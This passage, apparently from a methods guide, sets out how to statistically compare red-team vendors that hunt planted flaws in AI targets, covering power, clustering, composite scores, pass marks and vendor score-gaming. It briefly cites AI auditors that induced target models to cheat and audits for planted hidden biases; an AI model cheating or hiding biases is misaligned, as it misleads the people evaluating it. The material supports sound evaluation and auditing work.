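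The vendors may still differ despite a *p*-value of 0.45. Arawjo's recommended interval for the difference (the Bonett–Price interval) runs from A being 10 points worse than B to 29 points better. Bowyer and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that one side is better. If the buyer starts with no opinion about how discordant seeds will divide, a 10–6 split makes it about 83% likely that A has the higher recall. A buyer who must hire one of the two now, and cares only about overall recall, should lean towards A, but 83% is weak grounds for replacing a vendor that already does good work.

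All these calculations assume the adjudicator's rulings are correct. Arawjo warns against running significance tests on a language model's uncorrected judgements, even when the model agrees well with people, because a small bias towards one side can look like a real difference.

### How many seeds to plant

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. If *D* is the share of discordant seeds and δ is the true gap in recall, the number of seeds needed is

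$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{D}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{D-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Medical researchers plan comparisons of two diagnostic methods this way. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a trial protocol on tooth decay, gives the same formula. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, *z*ₐ/₂ is 1.96 and *z*ᵦ is 0.84, and the results are:

| True gap in recall | 20% of seeds discordant | 30% discordant | 40% discordant |
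|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 626 | 940 | 1,254 |
| 10 points | 155 | 234 | 312 |
| 20 points | 37 | 57 | 77 |
| 30 points | impossible | 24 | 33 |

Halving the gap between two vendors roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed to detect it. A and B differ by 10 points and disagree on 40% of the seeds, so the buyer would need about 312 seeds to detect a gap of that size reliably. With 40 seeds, the exact test would detect it only about one time in ten. At this level of disagreement, a gap must be at least about 28 points for 40 seeds to detect it reliably.

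Vendors that find and miss mostly the same flaws are easier to separate, because the difference between their scores is less noisy. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from AI models that answer questions about videos, in which a 3-point gain from a change that altered few answers was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from one that altered many. A and B are a bad case, since whether A found a seed was almost no guide to whether B did. Giving each vendor its own set of seeds would have required about 330 per vendor, only slightly more than the 312 needed when they shared a set. The saving is larger for language models, which resemble one another more. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that testing models on the same questions typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from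 a public leaderboard.

Kotawala shows that users get half the sample size they need if they take the figure for two separate groups from the popular programs G*Power or R's pwr package and multiply it by one minus the correlation. For recall of 65% against 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

Recent AI evaluations often report what size of difference they could have detected. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compared AI agents on sets of 60 tasks. A method that truly fixed 5% of the tasks and broke none would have reached significance only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, has 45 scenarios per comparison. Its smallest detectable gap is 18.5 points when 10 scenarios are discordant, meaning the two results differ, and 42.4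 points when all 45 are. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness test for language models, raised one part from 30 pairs of prompts to 50 after a power calculation showed that 30 could have revealed only flagrant bias. Even a 3-to-1 split among discordant pairs takes about 30 of them to detect.

Without a power calculation, nobody can interpret a negative result. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies audits that look for signs that a model saw a test's questions during training. When an audit reports "no evidence", the model may be clean, or the audit may have been too small to detect contamination. The paper also checks a standard normal-approximation formula for choosing the sample size. The formula failed in all nine cases where it could be tested properly, because the approximation is unreliable in small samples. Simulating the actual test gave safer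 estimates.

An organiser can do the same in an afternoon. They assume plausible recall figures for two vendors and a plausible overlap, simulate 10,000 sets of results, run the planned test on each, and count how often it reaches significance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, also recommends weighing statistical power against budget when choosing the number of items. But it doesn't cover red-team testing, so organisers have no official figure to copy.

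### Seeds that share a target

The calculations so far treat the 40 seeds as independent, but they sit in eight targets, five to each. A vendor that never works out how a target's tools function may miss all five of its seeds for one reason. With *m* seeds per target and a correlation of ρ between results on the same target, the variance grows by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

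If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 40 seeds carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. A's interval then widens from 60–86% to 52–89%. Kish's effective sample size makes a similar adjustment for unequal weights, and a weighted score on clustered seeds loses precision from both the weights and the clustering.

| Arrangement | Seeds | Design effect | Equivalent independent seeds |
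|---|---|---|---|
| 8 targets, 5 seeds each | 40 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 8 targets, 10 seeds each | 80 | 3.7 | 22 |
| 20 targets, 2 seeds each | 40 | 1.3 | 31 |
| 40 targets, 1 seed each | 40 | 1 | 40 |

Doubling the seeds in the same eight targets adds almost no information, because however many seeds the organiser plants in them, they are worth at most 8/0.3, or about 27, independent seeds. New targets cost more to build but are a better use of the budget.

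The effect can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the margin of error (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

When comparing two vendors, the correlation that matters is that of the differences between them. Suppose one target is so confusing that both vendors miss all its seeds. Each vendor's own recall becomes less certain, but the comparison is unaffected because the difference on every seed is zero. Clustering harms the comparison when one vendor does better across a whole target, perhaps because it has a specialist in that kind of system. Suppose the results of A and B divide by target like this, with points calculated at weights of 10, 5 and 1 and a charge of 1 point per false alarm:

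| Target | Seeds only A found | Seeds only B found | B's false alarms minus A's | B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Four clean targets | – | – | 0, 2, 2, 3 | 0, −2, −2, −3 |

B did better on the first three targets and A on the last four. The correlation of the differences within a target is about 0.24. If the organiser plants seeds in groups of five, this gives a design effect of nearly 2, so detecting a 10-point gap takes about 610 seeds instead of 312.

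McNemar's test has a version for clustered data, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used to compare patients' answers with their relatives', because each patient and relative answered several questions. The large-sample form of the ordinary test divides the squared difference by the number of discordant seeds: (10 − 6)²/16 = 1. When targets are the same size, the clustered version divides the same squared difference by the sum of the squared differences for each target, which is 30 here. This lowers the statistic to 0.53 and raises *p* from 0.32 to 0.47.

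Both versions are approximate with only eight targets. An exact alternative is to swap the vendors' names on every possible combination of targets and count how often the total gap is at least as large as the real one. For A and B, this happens in 61% of combinations.

Even a small correlation matters in a large cluster. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The score differences between the models ranked fourth and fifth had a within-subject correlation of only 0.036. But with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to separate the two models from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

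### Repeated runs and different testers

An automated vendor may find a seed on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. Running it several times and averaging the results removes some of this noise, but not the luck of which flaws the organiser planted. Roughly, the variance of measured recall is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{target}}}{t}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tester}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nr}$$

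for *t* targets, *k* testers or teams, *n* seeds and *r* runs of each seed. More runs shrink only the last term.

Miller works through a case in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across items. One-third of the variance then comes from the choice of items and two-thirds from the runs. Leaving aside differences between targets and testers, 40 seeds would give these results:

| Plan | Runs in total | Standard error of recall |
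|---|---|---|
| 40 seeds, run once | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 seeds, run 4 times | 160 | 5.6 points |
| 40 seeds, run without limit | unlimited | 4.6 points |
| 160 seeds, run once | 160 | 4.0 points |

Running 160 new seeds once each gives a smaller standard error than rerunning the original 40 any number of times.

Repeats help more when run-to-run noise dominates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that it usually does when comparing two language models on the same questions. In one comparison of two training runs that began from the same model, noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from the runs. Red-team vendors probably differ more than those models did, which makes the choice of planted flaws matter more. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) shows the opposite extreme. It ran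 36 coding tasks 13 times each, giving 468 paired results per model. The design effect for the differences was as high as 12.4, so in the worst case those results were worth about 38 independent ones.

An organiser should therefore not count ten runs on one planted flaw as ten planted flaws. With 30 sessions per planted bias, Talaei and colleagues could measure fairly well how often Petri found the preference for owls (37% of sessions) and the one for Fanta (33%). But results from two biases aren't enough to estimate how often Petri would find a third.

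Scores also depend on who does the testing. When Slater and colleagues gave their AI auditors no extra material, Grok 4.5 as the auditor got both target models to cheat, while scores with GPT-5.6 Sol stayed near the bottom of the scale. Human teams probably vary too, and they can't repeat a test because, as Wang notes, people can't forget what they thought the first time. To measure this variation, the organiser can give the same targets to two teams from one vendor. If that is too expensive, the contract should name the people who took the test, since their colleagues might score differently.

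### Intervals for weighted scores and false alarms

The Wilson formula does not apply to a score with severity weights or penalties. The usual substitute is the bootstrap. The organiser draws eight targets at random from the eight seeded ones and four from the four clean ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from all the results on those targets. The organiser repeats the draw and the calculation 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Drawing whole targets keeps each target's seeds and false alarms together. To compare two vendors, the organiser uses the same draws for both and records the difference in their scores each time.

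B leads A by 9 points (101 to 92), but the bootstrap interval for that lead, calculated from the results by target given earlier, runs from roughly 35 points behind to 55 ahead.

Even that is too optimistic. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because none of the bootstrap methods he tried reached its stated coverage on paired found-or-missed data. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem for F-scores and recommend Bayesian intervals there. With eight targets, an ordinary *t*-interval calculated from the eight target-level differences is safer. For B's 9-point lead, this interval runs from 50 points behind to 68 ahead. For B's 17-percentage-point lead in severity-weighted recall, calculated without any penalties, it runs from 21 points behind to 54 ahead. The choice of weights changed which vendor led, but the test doesn't establish that either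 vendor is better under any of these weights.

False alarms separate A and B much more clearly, with 6 for A and 24 for B. If the false alarms were independent, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally careful vendors would be about 0.001. They may well not be independent, because a vendor that misunderstands one feature can file five wrong findings about it. Comparing the vendors target by target avoids this problem. B filed more false alarms than A on ten of the 12 targets and the same number on the other two. If the vendors were equally careful, either would be equally likely to have more on each of those ten targets, so the probability of the same vendor having more on all ten is *p* = 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

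On the clean targets alone, treating each false alarm as independent gives *p* = 0.04 for the 8-to-1 split, but the name-swapping test gives 0.25. With four clean targets, that test can't give a *p*-value below 0.125. An organiser who wants to compare false-alarm rates on clean targets alone needs at least six of them to get below 0.05.

### Several vendors and their ranks

Comparing every pair of vendors takes three tests for three vendors and 45 for ten. If each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, then with 45 tests some pair will probably look different by luck. One common procedure first uses Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several vendors, to check whether they differ at all. It then applies McNemar's test to each pair, with Holm's correction for multiple tests. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* used these steps to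 compare five language models on the same 100 questions about orthodontics.

Suppose C found 12 seeds that B missed, and B found 2 that C missed. Between C and A, those counts were 8 and 2. Cochran's Q gives *p* = 0.02, so the three vendors probably aren't all equal. The *p*-values for the pairs are 0.013 (C and B), 0.11 (C and A) and 0.45 (A and B). Holm's method multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the last by one, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The first becomes 0.04 and the second 0.22, so C has higher recall than B, if we ignore clustering, but the other two differences aren't significant.

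The buyer can turn this into a range of ranks, with C first or second, B second or third, and A anywhere from first to third. Publishing these ranges is more honest than publishing "1. C, 2. A, 3. B". Arawjo's software similarly groups results into bands that mark statistical ties. *evalci* (2026), another program for comparing AI models, applies the correction to every pair, including pairs the user would rather leave out.

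Correcting for more comparisons takes more seeds. With the simplest correction, which divides the 5% equally among the pairs, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 416 seeds with three vendors, instead of 312 without the correction, and about 670 with ten vendors. Even a very large test can leave ranks unsettled. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were too few to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, or six after allowing for clustering by subject.

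### What a buyer can do with 20 to 40 seeds

Most buyers can't plant 300 flaws, but a small test can still catch a vendor that is much worse than it should be. Suppose a competent vendor finds 70% of flaws and an incompetent one finds 30%, and the buyer rejects any vendor that finds fewer than 10 of 20 independent planted flaws. The buyer would reject the incompetent vendor 95% of the time and the competent one only 2% of the time. Clustering the flaws in a few targets raises both error rates, so the buyer should spread them across as many targets as possible.

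Comparing one vendor with a fixed minimum also takes fewer seeds than comparing two vendors, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain. Suppose the buyer requires recall above 60%. A vendor exactly at 60% would find 30 or more of 40 seeds only 3.5% of the time, so A's 30 finds are reasonable evidence that it meets the requirement. The same vendor would find 26 or more 32% of the time, so B's 26 finds are not enough to show that B does. The organiser has to decide in advance whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. If it counts as a fail, a vendor with a true recall of 65% will usually fail.

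*Qistas* reports any group of fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample", and Arawjo's software gives no statistics below 15 items. By either standard, the buyer's eight critical seeds are too few to show which vendor is better at finding critical flaws, but the buyer can still list the ones each vendor missed.

Buyers that test every year can pool the rounds. For each pair of vendors, the organiser adds up the discordant seeds from all rounds and runs McNemar's test on the totals. If A and B split the discordant seeds 10 to 6 in every round, four rounds would give 40 to 24 and *p* = 0.06, and five would give 50 to 30 and *p* = 0.03. Each round needs new seeds and preferably new targets. Pooling also assumes that the vendors stay roughly the same, which is doubtful for an automated service that changes its underlying model twice a year.

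Laboratory schemes pool rounds too. Judging the significance of an L-score takes at least five different substances, so Beavis and colleagues combine their a-scores across rounds to let laboratories follow their performance over time. Squaring the scores hides whether a laboratory is missing substances or reporting ones that aren't there, so a red-team buyer should pool finds and false alarms separately.

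Testing after every round also makes a false difference more likely. If the buyer tests at the 5% level after each of five rounds and stops at the first significant result, two equally good vendors have about a 14% chance of being declared different. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for hidden biases in language models in stages, used a method called alpha spending. It sets a very strict threshold for the early stages and keeps most of the allowed 5% false-positive rate for the last. The buyer could also agree to compare the vendors only once, after the fifth round.

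It is often sensible to declare a tie and choose on price, speed or the quality of the reports. "Tie" should then mean only that the test couldn't separate the vendors. Showing that they are close takes as many seeds as showing a difference. The tooth-decay protocol includes a version of its formula for testing whether one method is worse than another by no more than an agreed margin. For two equally good vendors that disagree on 40% of seeds, with a margin of 10 points, that formula gives about 308 seeds.

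## Combining the parts into a grade

By now the organiser has each vendor's recall at each severity, precision, false alarms on clean targets and count of unplanted flaws. It can combine these into a composite score, set a pass mark for each result, or publish them as a profile with no total. A composite is most useful for choosing a vendor, pass marks for accrediting one, and a profile for showing a vendor what to improve.

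### A composite score

One simple composite multiplies weighted recall by the accuracy multiplier from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC):

$$\text{composite} = \text{weighted recall} \times \left[1-(1-\text{precision})^4\right]$$

| Weights (critical, high, moderate) | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 75 | 62 | 53 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 68 | 69 | 55 |
| 10, 5, 1 | 61 | 75 | 56 |

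C comes last under all three sets of weights because of its false alarms. A leads under equal weights, and B leads under the other two.

A buyer can hire only one vendor, so it has to weigh recall against false alarms. If it sets the formula for a composite score in advance, it chooses the weights before it knows which vendor they favour.

But very different vendors can earn the same composite score. C scores 56 under the steepest weights, and so would a vendor that found 56% of the flaws by weight and raised no false alarms. The score also depends on one buyer's priorities, so a hospital's 75 for vendor B is little help to a small company with one engineer to check findings.

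Guidance on laboratory proficiency testing also discourages composites, for similar reasons. ISO (2015), a standard on the statistics of such testing, advises organisers to use combined scores "only with caution", because a total over different substances can hide a consistent error on one of them. A minor revision, ISO (2022), lists no change to that advice. Thompson (2006), a protocol for chemistry laboratories, recommends against issuing combined scores as a general practice, because non-experts may misread them once they are separated from the individual results. Similarly, a red-team vendor could miss every planted data leak year after year and still earn a respectable composite.

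### A pass mark on each part

Suppose the buyer requires a vendor to find at least 7 of the 8 critical seeds and at least 24 of all 40, and to file no more than 8 false alarms on the four clean targets. Vendor B meets all three requirements. Vendor A fails because it found too few critical seeds, and Vendor C fails because it filed 50 false alarms.

With a pass mark for each part, a vendor can't make up for a weak result in one part with a strong result in another. That suits accreditation, where a regulator needs to know whether each vendor is good enough but doesn't need to rank them.

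However, each extra pass mark gives a competent vendor another chance to fail through bad luck. B found exactly 7 critical seeds and filed exactly 8 false alarms on clean targets. If those results reflected its true ability, and results were independent, B would pass all three parts of a repeat test less than 40% of the time. An organiser should therefore set few pass marks, put them low enough that a competent vendor will usually clear them, and allow a retest on new seeds. Retests also help weak vendors. A vendor with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two.

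Pass marks should reflect what the work requires, not how the other entrants did. Thompson describes laboratory schemes that set the tolerated error from the participants' own results. About 95% of participants then get an acceptable score in every round, even if none are good enough.

The payment-card industry uses pass marks to approve security vendors. Many businesses that accept cards online must have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024). The council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017) requires an independent laboratory to test each vendor's scanning product before approval and again every year. The annual test includes newly published vulnerabilities.

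The rules for this test mention a "failing score" but don't give the pass mark, and they classify the results as the council's confidential information. The exam for vendors' employees has a published pass mark of 75% on 50 multiple-choice questions, and candidates may retake it once, within 30 days of failing, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) Qualification*.

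A vendor whose product fails the annual test has some time to put things right:

| Days after the renewal date without a pass | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | The vendor's entry on the public list turns red, but it can normally keep working |
| 90 | The council removes the vendor from the list |
| 120 | The vendor loses the chance to return by passing the test without a new application |

The vendor can appeal a failing result only if the cause was entirely outside its control, such as a technical failure at the laboratory. It has 14 days after its debriefing call to submit evidence, and the council will not reverse the laboratory's technical findings.

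The timetable is worth copying for red-team vendors, since one bad round may be bad luck. The appeal rule is too narrow, because deciding whether a finding matches a planted flaw often takes judgement.

### A profile with no total

A profile is best for feedback because it shows a vendor where it went wrong. Vendor A can see that it needs to get better at finding critical flaws, and vendor C can see that it needs to check its findings before sending them. They couldn't learn this from their composite scores of 61 and 56. ISO suggests labelling participants with codes in published charts so that each can find its own results without identifying anyone else's.

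Thompson also advises organisers not to rank laboratories. A laboratory's rank changes more from round to round than its score does, and the laboratory with the best score in a single round is unlikely to be "the best".

Laboratory schemes with non-numerical results mostly use simple methods. *Survey on performance evaluation in non-quantitative Proficiency Testing* (Mancin, van Putten and Tiikkainen, 2024) received usable answers from 67 organisers, most of them European. For every type of test, "basic judgement" was the most common method, ahead of points-based scoring and more elaborate statistics. Schemes that use points can base them on the consequences of an error. In an example from ISO, a laboratory gets 0 points for identifying a microbe correctly, 1 for a mistake that wouldn't change the patient's treatment, and 3 for one that would lead to the wrong treatment.

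A buyer can also combine the three forms by rejecting any vendor that misses an essential minimum, using a composite to choose among the rest, and sending every vendor its own profile.

### A full scorecard

This scorecard gives 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 8 critical seeds | 50% (22–78) | 88% (53–98) | 100% (68–100) |
| Recall, 12 high seeds | 67% (39–86) | 75% (47–91) | 92% (65–99) |
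| Recall, 20 moderate seeds | 90% (70–97) | 50% (30–70) | 85% (64–95) |
| Recall, all 40 seeds | 75% (60–86) | 65% (50–78) | 90% (77–96) |
| Precision | 85% (71–93) | 54% (41–67) | 20% (15–26) |
| False alarms per clean target | 0.25 (0–1.4) | 2 (0.9–3.9) | 12.5 (9.3–16.5) |
| Genuine unplanted flaws | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Composite, weights 10, 5, 1 | 61 (41–81) | 75 (60–89) | 56 (45–67) |
| Composite, all agreed weights | 60–68 | 69–75 | 55–57 |
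| Pass marks | Fails on critical seeds | Passes | Fails on false alarms |

The intervals treat seeds and findings as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The composite's intervals are also approximate. The "all agreed weights" row shows how much the composite changes if a critical flaw is worth 3 to 10 moderate ones and a high flaw is worth 2 to 5. B leads throughout that range, but the intervals for A and B overlap a great deal, so luck is a bigger source of doubt here than the choice of weights.

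The verdicts might read:

- **Vendor A:** Its findings are usually real, and it is thorough on moderate flaws. It missed four of the eight critical ones, so a buyer should use it only where such flaws are unlikely or another tester is looking for them.
- **Vendor B:** It found seven of the eight critical flaws and passed every part, two of them with nothing to spare. Nearly half of its findings are false alarms. It is the best fit for this buyer, but the evidence that it is better than A is weak.
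- **Vendor C:** It found more than the others, including every critical flaw, but four in five of its findings are false alarms. The buyer should ask whether C can filter its reports before ruling it out.

### Conditions to hold equal or report

A vendor with twice as many hours will probably find more flaws, so the organiser should record the test conditions alongside each grade. The organiser should set the same conditions for every vendor on anything the buyer would decide in a real contract, and let vendors choose the rest as long as they report it.

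The buyer normally sets the budget and the level of access. If vendors charge different rates, the organiser can't give them both equal hours and equal budgets. Equal hours are better for comparing skill, but equal budgets suit a buyer choosing a supplier, because an expensive tester then has to find more per hour to justify its price.

Every vendor should get the same documents, accounts, usage limits and version of the target, because access can affect results as much as skill. The auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded far more often when it had an automated tool for making the model continue raw text. If only one vendor had that access, it could look much better than an equally skilled rival.

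Tools and staff are part of what a vendor sells, so the organiser should let each vendor choose its own. The scorecard should list the people who worked on the test, their hours, and the exact versions of any AI models they used.

Vendors with equal budgets may spend very different amounts. In the AIxCC final, each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits. Team Atlanta, the winner, used 87% of its computing budget, while Lacrosse, which came last, used 8%. Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their language-model credits, according to Zhang and colleagues. A scorecard should therefore show both how much each vendor was allowed and how much it used.

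### Breakdowns that look like a lack of skill

The AIxCC final had seven phases, with new challenges in each. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Team Atlanta was visibly ahead late in the second phase, but it gained most of its winning margin after those two systems had stopped.

Other systems failed in narrower ways. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability, then ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving that bugs existed, but a fault in its submission software left it with only 14.2 points for patches.

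The Java challenges allow a fairer comparison of skill, because the organisers released nearly all the planted Java bugs in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Theori scored 31.6 points for proofs on these challenges and Team Atlanta scored 27.0, although Theori came third overall. The comparison is still imperfect, because Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge involving the Java program POI.

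Reliability deserves some credit. A customer whose tester stops on the third day gets no findings after that, however skilled the tester is. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. But a vendor with unreliable software needs a different remedy from one that can't find flaws, and a buyer may be willing to wait for the software to improve.

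The organiser can report recall over all seeds and recall over only the seeds a vendor had a chance to find. Suppose vendor A's tools never connected to one target, so A found none of the five seeds there. A's 30 finds would be 75% of all 40 seeds but 86% of the 35 it had a chance to find. If the fault was A's, the main grade should use the 75% figure. If the organiser caused the failure, A should get another attempt, or the organiser should drop that target for every vendor.

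A vendor could blame a breakdown for every target where it did badly. To prevent this, the organiser can decide in advance what counts as a breakdown and record each vendor's activity on the target itself. In AIxCC, teams chose which logs to upload, and Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't tell why a system had missed a particular bug.

A practice round prevents many breakdowns. AIxCC held three unscored rounds before its final, and these rounds exposed faults in both the organisers' and the teams' systems. A buyer could give vendors one practice target for a day to check their logins, usage limits and report format.

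### How vendors can game the score

**Flooding** means filing many weak findings in the hope that some match a seed. The AIxCC multiplier does little to stop a careful vendor from doing this. If A added 20 wrong guesses, its composite under weights of 10, 5 and 1 would fall only from 61 to 59. One more critical seed would raise it by about 6 points, so adding the guesses would raise A's expected score if there were better than about a one-in-three chance that one of them hit a critical seed A had missed. The organiser can prevent this by deducting a fixed number of points for each false alarm, or by scoring only a set number of findings from the top of each vendor's list. It should also require a working attack for every match.

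**Splitting** means reporting one flaw as several. If C split each of its 40 real findings into five and nobody noticed, its precision would rise from 20% to 56% and its composite from 56 to 91. The defence is to merge findings that share a root cause before counting. Because AIxCC penalised surplus patches, four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they knew about, as a buyer would want.

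**Withholding** findings can help or harm the buyer. C could have raised its composite from 56 to 87 by leaving out its low-confidence findings, and most buyers would welcome that because nearly all of them were false alarms. Withholding is harmful when a vendor keeps back a possible critical flaw to protect its precision, or saves a real one to use on another customer. Letting vendors submit an unscored list of leads removes the first motive. The organiser can detect the second by searching the target's records for attacks that triggered a seed and comparing them with the vendor's report. One triggered but unreported seed may be an oversight, but a vendor with several should explain them.

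**Inflating severity** does not affect the composite, which uses the organiser's grades, but it does affect which findings the buyer reads first. The organiser should therefore grade the vendor's ratings separately and penalise errors in both directions. Some vendors have a motive to rate flaws too low. In the payment-card scheme, the vendor's customer passes its scan only if the report contains no medium or high vulnerabilities. The PCI Security Standards Council lets vendors change a rating, but its *FAQ Response* says they should base the change on the customer's own systems and not on general assumptions. A red-team vendor whose customer must show the report to a regulator has the same conflict of interest, and the buyer can likewise ask for a specific written reason for each rating.

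**Sending the best staff** makes a vendor's service look better in the test than it will be for customers. To prevent this, the organiser can pick the test team at random from the vendor's list of everyone who might work on the contract. A buyer can also plant a few flaws in later paid work without saying where. With automated services, the equivalent problem is that the product may change after the test. The payment-card council requires vendors to report any significant change to an approved scanner and can demand a new test within a month.

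### The order of work

The organiser first writes down the whole grading rule, including the match standard, weights, penalties, pass marks, conditions and grounds for appeal. Vendors should see everything except the answer key and any details that would reveal the planted flaws.

The next step is to score some invented vendors, including absurd ones, and check that the results make sense. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, the composite gives:

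| Invented vendor | Composite |
|---|---|
| Reports one critical seed and nothing else | 6 |
| Finds all 40 seeds but files 960 false alarms | 15 |
| Finds all 8 critical seeds and nothing else | 50 |
| Finds every seed except the 8 critical ones | 50 |

The last two vendors tie. If the buyer would much rather hire one of them, it needs different weights or a minimum for critical flaws. The organiser should also score a vendor that reports nothing, since its precision is zero divided by zero and the rule has to cover that case. The organiser can then run repeated simulations with random results to see how often the better of two vendors would win.

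The organiser can now run the test but should not change the rule once vendors have started. The adjudicator rules on anonymous findings, and a second person reviews any ruling that could change a pass or fail. ISO recommends such reviews for results close to an important threshold. B would fail if it lost one of its seven critical matches, so the second person should review all seven.

Vendors then receive the rulings on their own findings, with the evidence, and have perhaps two weeks to appeal. Someone who did not make the original ruling should decide each appeal. If the decision changes how the organiser interprets a rule, for example by accepting a new trigger for a seed, the change should apply to every vendor.

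Appeals can distort the results because vendors contest only the rulings that hurt them, and a vendor with many rejected findings has many chances to win. If C persuaded the organiser that 8 of its 160 false alarms were real but unplanted flaws, its composite would rise from 56 to 63, above A's 61. To balance this, the organiser should also recheck a random sample of the unappealed rulings, including those in each vendor's favour.

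Laboratory schemes have formal rules for this stage. ISO/IEC (2023), the current standard for organisations that run proficiency tests, has separate sections on complaints and appeals. Roughly, an appeal is a request for the organiser to reconsider a decision, while a complaint is about anything else, such as a late delivery. The new edition has more detail on handling appeals than the previous one, according to UKAS's *Technical Bulletin ISO IEC 17043 2023 publication and transition* (2023). Organisers had until 31 May 2026 to adopt it, according to ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023*.

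Eurachem's *Revision of 17043* lists two policies that the standard requires, and a red-team test needs both. One covers when to release the correct answers. Vendors need to see a seed to dispute a miss, but the seed is then no longer safe to reuse. An organiser that wants to reuse seeds can instead have an independent reviewer check every miss against the vendor's report.

The other policy covers how participants may use their reports. The organiser should publish the full scorecard with the test conditions, and require any vendor that advertises its composite to link to that scorecard. Otherwise C could truthfully advertise that it found every critical flaw, and its customers would learn about the false alarms only when they received their first report.
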